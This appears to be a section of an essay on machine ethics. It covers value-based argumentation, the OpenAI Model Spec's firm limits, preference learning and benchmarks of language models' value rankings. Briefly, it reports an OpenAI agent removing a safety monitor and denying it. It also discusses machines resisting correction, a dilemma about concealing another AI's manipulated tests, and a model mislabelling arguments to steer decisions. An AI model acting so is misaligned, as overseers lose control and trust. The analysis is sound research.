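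Mistakes matter more when genuine exceptions are rare. Suppose obeying a certain rule is wrong once in 10,000 cases. A machine recognises every such case, but also mistakes one ordinary case in 1,000 for an exception. Over 10,000 cases, it will break the rule rightly once and wrongly about ten times. If the rule keeps vehicles out of a park and the one genuine exception saves a life, it may be acceptable to let in ten vans unnecessarily.

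The trade-off looks much worse for the rule that a machine must let its operators stop and correct it. This rule also serves a purpose, and nothing in Bench-Capon and Modgil's argument exempts it. But a machine that ranks values badly most needs correcting, and is also most likely to conclude that correction would defeat the rule's purpose. This is a good reason to have some norms that a machine may not decide for itself to break, even though it will sometimes obey them when it shouldn't.

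### Firm limits and judgement at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that train AI models have to decide which norms to treat in this way. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the revision's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

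OpenAI wants models to use judgement for a reason close to Bench-Capon and Modgil's. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company writes that a model which takes instructions only literally fails in cases that "its users or governors did not fully anticipate". But OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec.

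A system that controlled the bollards on these principles would presumably report the heart attack and ask for permission to lower them. This is better than a fixed barrier, and safer than letting the machine decide for itself to break the rule, provided that somebody answers in time. Otherwise, the ambulance may still be stuck outside.

OpenAI's Model Spec settles conflicts between instructions mainly by their authority. Mowshowitz explains that only the Spec itself can contain instructions at the highest level, called root. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override guidelines. Similarly, under the legal principle *lex superior*, a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention this principle among the ways earlier legal-reasoning programs settled conflicts between rules. A value ordering instead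 settles conflicts by comparing the purposes the rules serve.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) introduced its "red-line principles" by calling human safety and human rights paramount, and Mowshowitz reports that these principles have not changed. In the new version, OpenAI also tells models to support human attempts to correct them or shut them down, and not to get round a prohibition by delegating the task. Root-level rules now put more emphasis on preventing violations of the law. A model that followed these rules strictly would have little freedom to do what the driver does on the empty road.

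OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, written before the spec's October revision, explains why the company does not let models decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society. The models would be applying OpenAI's view of the good, which would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Bench-Capon and Modgil had a similar worry and would let agents rank values differently, while OpenAI leaves more of the choices to users. The company still decides which choices users may make, and it can change them. In the October revision, it moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now override it.

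Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as emphasising character and virtue, while the Spec emphasises principles and rules of action, and thinks the difference has grown. The constitution's emphasis is closer to Bench-Capon's leaning towards virtue ethics. It is compatible with firm limits, but the more a developer relies on a model's character, the more it matters whether training has produced the intended character.

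Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Bench-Capon and Modgil wanted machines to reason about values because of such cases. The Spec's firm limits do not guarantee obedience either. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Constantin reports that a week before the revision the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A model can ignore a written limit, as a driver can ignore the sign at the park entrance. To get the certainty of a bollard, a developer has to make the action impossible from outside the model, which also prevents it when breaking the rule would be justified, as a bollard keeps out an ambulance.

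## Where would the values come from, and can the method work with learned systems?

In all the earlier examples, a designer had already named the values, ranked them, listed the situations and actions, and marked which values each action promotes or demotes. One can object that the designer has therefore made most of the moral judgments, and that the argumentation only calculates the result. Bench-Capon has a partial answer for the ranking and much less of one for the other inputs.

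### Recovering a ranking from decisions and stories

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that designers look for the ranking of values in choices a society has already made, such as court decisions, which often depend on the values a judge prefers. Chorley and Bench-Capon's program AGATHA (2005) builds a theory, including an ordering of values, to explain a set of past cases, then revises it to explain more of them until it has the best theory it can find. The ordering may need updating, since judges sometimes overrule precedents when values change. A ranking could also explain past decisions perfectly and still be unfit for any machine, as one drawn from the decisions of courts that enforced slavery would be.

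In 2007 Bench-Capon and colleagues presented a dialogue game that takes a VAF and a set of arguments someone accepts, and finds the audiences, if any, that would accept that set. In the earlier example with red and blue, anyone with a strict ranking who accepts A and C must put red first, and anyone who accepts A and B must put blue first. No ranking fits a person who accepts B and C, because B attacks C and both promote blue. Either that person is inconsistent or the designer has got an attack or a label wrong.

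Bench-Capon and Modgil also recommend fables, which were written to advocate particular rankings of values. The choices in a fable are clear, and the approved one is usually obvious. But someone still has to choose the fable. In Aesop's story the ant lets the grasshopper starve, and a designer who took the ant for the hero would build a machine that also refused to help the starving.

All these methods recover only the ranking of values. Someone must already have specified which values are at stake in each case or story and which actions promote them.

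### Millions of joint actions

The traffic example has 25 joint actions because it involves two vehicles with five options each. Each extra vehicle multiplies the total by five, so ten vehicles have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. If every driver has a progress value and a safety value, and pedestrians share one safety value, there are 21 values to mark for each joint action. That comes to about 205 million marks for a single situation, not counting the situations that follow it.

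No designer would enter these by hand. A program can calculate from positions and speeds which cars will collide, and most collisions start between two cars, so it can check the cars in pairs. Ten vehicles make 45 pairs with 25 joint actions each, or 1,125 in all, which is manageable but leaves out pile-ups. No similar calculation can determine whether a remark demotes dignity or a tax demotes enterprise, so people have to supply those marks or a learned system has to estimate them.

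### Learning from people's choices

Preference learning does without the marks. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model that gives each output a score. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores. The probability is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as *r*_A rises further above *r*_B. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

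Suppose 100 people compare a proposal to raise taxes with a proposal to cut them. Sixty rank equality first and choose the rise; 40 rank enterprise first and choose the cut. If *P* is the probability of choosing the rise, the probability of these choices is *P*⁶⁰(1 − *P*)⁴⁰, which is highest when *P* is 0.6. The gap between the two proposals' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The gap between the scores would be the same if all 100 people were torn and each had a 60% chance of choosing the rise. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. A system that always picks the output with the higher score will also propose the rise every time, so the 40 who chose against it have no more effect on the proposal than four would.

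A VAF treats the two camps as separate audiences that accept different arguments. It does not record how large they are, and someone has to name equality and enterprise before the framework can represent them. Some of the 60 may want the rise only because they think the government is going bankrupt, and the framework won't include that reason until someone asks them for it.

The camps disappear because the developer pooled the choices, but preference learning does not require pooling. A developer who knows who made each choice can fit separate scores for each group, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with the train travellers.

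Preference learning also has a large advantage over a hand-built model, because a reward model can score any output, including one about a situation that nobody listed. That score may be wrong if the situation is unfamiliar, but a value-labelled transition model gives no answer at all until someone extends it. The people who make the comparisons do not have to name a value either, which helps because few people could define kindness, but most can tell which of two letters to a grieving friend is kinder.

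### Are preferences enough?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most relied on preferences and never defined values. They build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist". Smart and colleagues summarise the approach as assuming that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting a system to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

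The tax example counts against the assumption that preferences represent values adequately. A voter who cares about equality and a voter who fears the state will go bankrupt make the same choice today. They will disagree if the treasury turns out to be full, but we couldn't predict that from their recorded choices.

A defender of preference learning can reply that choices are only evidence about values, and that more varied questions give better evidence. If the developer also asks about a tax rise when the treasury is full, the voters who feared bankruptcy will change sides. Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which a machine is never certain what people value and keeps learning from observation, questions and instruction. This seems a good reply to the complaint that choices hide reasons, but it doesn't help when the machine has learned both camps' values correctly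 and they still want different things.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Bench-Capon and Modgil considered machine learning in 2017 and decided against it. They argued that a norm learned from data has only as much authority as the number of cases that support it. Learning therefore suits rules rather than exceptions, and they were interested in exceptions. In law, a single decision by the right court can create an exception.

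Bench-Capon had found another reason for caution much earlier. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), he invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. Claimants had to meet six conditions. For example, women had to be at least 60 and men at least 65, and claimants had to live near the hospital if their spouse was an in-patient but far from it if their spouse was an out-patient. Since he had written the rule himself, he could check whether a neural network had learned it. He trained three networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each case had 64 inputs, of which 52 were irrelevant.

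The networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly. Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Age made almost no difference in two of the three networks, so a child could have claimed the pensioners' benefit. Distance made no difference in any of them. The networks still scored well because claimants who failed one condition usually failed others too. He calculated that a program that checked only four of the six conditions would still get about 99% right.

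Bench-Capon therefore made harder cases, in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and more data in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021).

| Training cases | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on single-failure cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary (1993) | 99% | 72–77% |
| 2,400 single-failure (1993) | 99% | 98% |
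| 50,000 ordinary (2021) | 99.8% | 81–83% |
| 50,000 single-failure (2021) | about 99% | about 98% |

The 1993 figures for single-failure training leave out one network, which never learned the task. The other two used better reasons than before, though they still wrongly let women qualify at 45 and men at 50. Their scores on ordinary cases hardly changed, so the usual test could not reveal the improvement. Bench-Capon could choose better training cases only because he already knew the rule, whereas nobody has a full rule for values to check a system against.

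Steging and colleagues also tested networks on a real law, the Dutch rule on when people must pay for damage they cause. It has ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 cases. After training on 500 cases, the networks decided 98–99% of similar ones correctly. An output of 1 meant that the person had to pay, and 0 meant that they did not. But when only a ground for holding the person responsible was missing, the largest networks' average output was 0.875, although the correct output was 0.

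The same networks did learn an exception. Under Dutch law a justification can make an otherwise unlawful act lawful, and when unlawfulness was the only condition missing, the average output was 0.018. The number of examples probably explains the difference. The design should give about fifteen cases among the 500 in training that lack only unlawfulness, and about four that lack only responsibility. So a network can learn an exception that comes up often enough, but exceptions are usually rare in the data, and the rare ones cause trouble.

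Current language models also learn from more than outcomes. Their training text includes judgments in which courts explain why they made an exception, and a user can put a single new precedent into the prompt. The 2017 argument that machine learning misses exceptions is therefore weaker now. The 1993 result still applies, because a high score does not show which considerations produced the answers.

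In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested language models on puzzles about lying witnesses. For example, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and the model has to say whether to believe that the train is late. Seven models from 2024 often failed, even on short puzzles. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. The test design also calls for caution, because the right answer was "no" in 91% of the puzzles with several lines of attack, and a program could have scored 91% on those by always answering "no".

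Bench-Capon later worked with machine learning despite his earlier refusal to use it. The University of Liverpool's page *Prof Trevor Bench-Capon* lists papers from 2022 and 2023, written with Mumford and Atkinson, that combine hand-built models of legal knowledge with machine learning. *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, which he wrote with Steging, Renooij and Verheij, made datasets from experiments of this kind public.

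### What do language models put first?

If a language model already has priorities, researchers may be able to measure them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LitmusValues to do this. It uses 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and 3,000 dilemmas in which two actions serve different values. In one, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for some values over others, and these wins determine each value's Elo rating, as in chess. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. They produce a ranking whether or not the model has stable priorities, although the two models that Chiu and colleagues checked were fairly consistent across different settings.

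Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models of the time. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth or eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models' stated rankings of values differed from the rankings revealed by their choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when they compared values in the abstract, but first when they chose between actions. The correlation between stated and revealed rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and −1 if they were opposite, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude.

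Some of this gap between models' stated values and their choices comes from how the questions are asked. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values, and ranked the stated values using only the definite answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between this ranking and its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many usually did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

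"It depends" may be a sensible answer to which of two values matters more. A model could reasonably give up a little privacy for a lot of safety but refuse to give up a lot of privacy for a little safety. A ranking cannot express these priorities because it ignores how much of each value is at stake.

Written principles do not settle the order of values either. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set one value against another, and found that twelve models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000. Some variation is expected because the models came from four companies, but the five OpenAI models are more informative because they share one Model Spec. In a random sample, all five failed a compliance check on 1.1% of requests. Among requests where their answers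 differed strongly, the figure was 5.1%, and some of these requests exposed direct conflicts between the Spec's principles. The three models used to check compliance often interpreted the Spec differently. OpenAI has since revised the Spec.

Models may also be too similar. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. The models clustered at the edge of the human range, which the researchers attribute to current alignment training. About half of the 21 models described in detail varied less in their answers than the people of any country, though one would expect a single model to vary less than a nation. The clustering of models from different companies is more worrying. Bench-Capon and Modgil warned designers against giving every agent the same ranking of values, and developers may be doing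 something close to that without having decided to.

### Does a stated ranking drive the output?

A ranking can describe a model's choices without causing them. One way to test whether it causes them is to give the model a ranking and see whether its choices follow it. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its prompt and ran the dilemmas again. The match between ranking and choices rarely improved and often got worse, as it consistently did for the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues report that in a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), prompting improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

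Naming a single value works better. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), asking for a response in line with a named value raised the score for value-aligned responses from 0.57 to 0.83. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), Kim, Hyeon and colleagues ask models to express a value at a chosen strength. They measure the result by ranking each response against other texts because, when several models scored the same text directly, they disagreed 48% of the time about whether it supported or opposed a value. Ranking reduced this disagreement to 29%.

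A plain ranking of values lacks degrees of this kind. But Kim and colleagues scale each value separately, so an 8 for equality and a 6 for enterprise do not mean that equality wins when the two conflict. Someone who sounds egalitarian may also be unwilling to give something up for equality.

Other researchers look inside the model. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes a way to read the priority between two values from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and to shift that priority by changing the activity at one layer. A successful shift would not prove that the model normally uses this activity to make decisions, since the intervention might work through a different mechanism. The paper calls for further causal tests to identify the model's own mechanism.

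### Keeping the ranking outside the model

A developer could avoid this uncertainty by keeping the ranking out of the language model. The model would propose arguments and label their values, and an ordinary program would store the ranking and work out which arguments an audience accepts. If the model could act only through that program, the ranking would drive the decision by design. The model could also supply arguments about situations no designer had listed, where a hand-built VAF is weakest.

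Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, proposed that people and machines should argue through ethical questions together. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) applies the idea to language models. In its example, a travel assistant offers beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user picks Miami, the assistant asks why, and the user cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai. That reason becomes an argument against Dubai, which the assistant can use when planning later trips. A reward model would have had only the choice of Miami to learn from, and that choice could equally mean that the user likes Florida.

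This is still a research plan, and it depends on how well language models handle arguments. On the 46 tasks in *ArgBench* (2026), larger models generally did better, but judging the quality of an argument was the hardest skill for all of them.

Labelling may be harder still. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated debates with human debates on the same 60 topics. The AI debates often appealed to at least as many of ten basic values as the human ones, but individual AI turns spread their appeal over more values at once. A VAF allows only one value per argument, so a person or program has to split such a turn into separate arguments or choose one value for it.

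The way a language model labels arguments with values can change the decision even if the ranking of values stays the same. If the argument for a tax rise promotes equality and the argument for a tax cut promotes enterprise, an audience that ranks equality first accepts the rise. If the model instead labels the argument for the cut "equality", on the grounds that growth helps the poor, the two arguments defeat each other and the ranking no longer decides between them. A model biased towards tax cuts could block the rise this way. Developers could look for such bias by having people independently label a sample of the same arguments. They could also swap two values in the ranking and check that the decision changes when it should.
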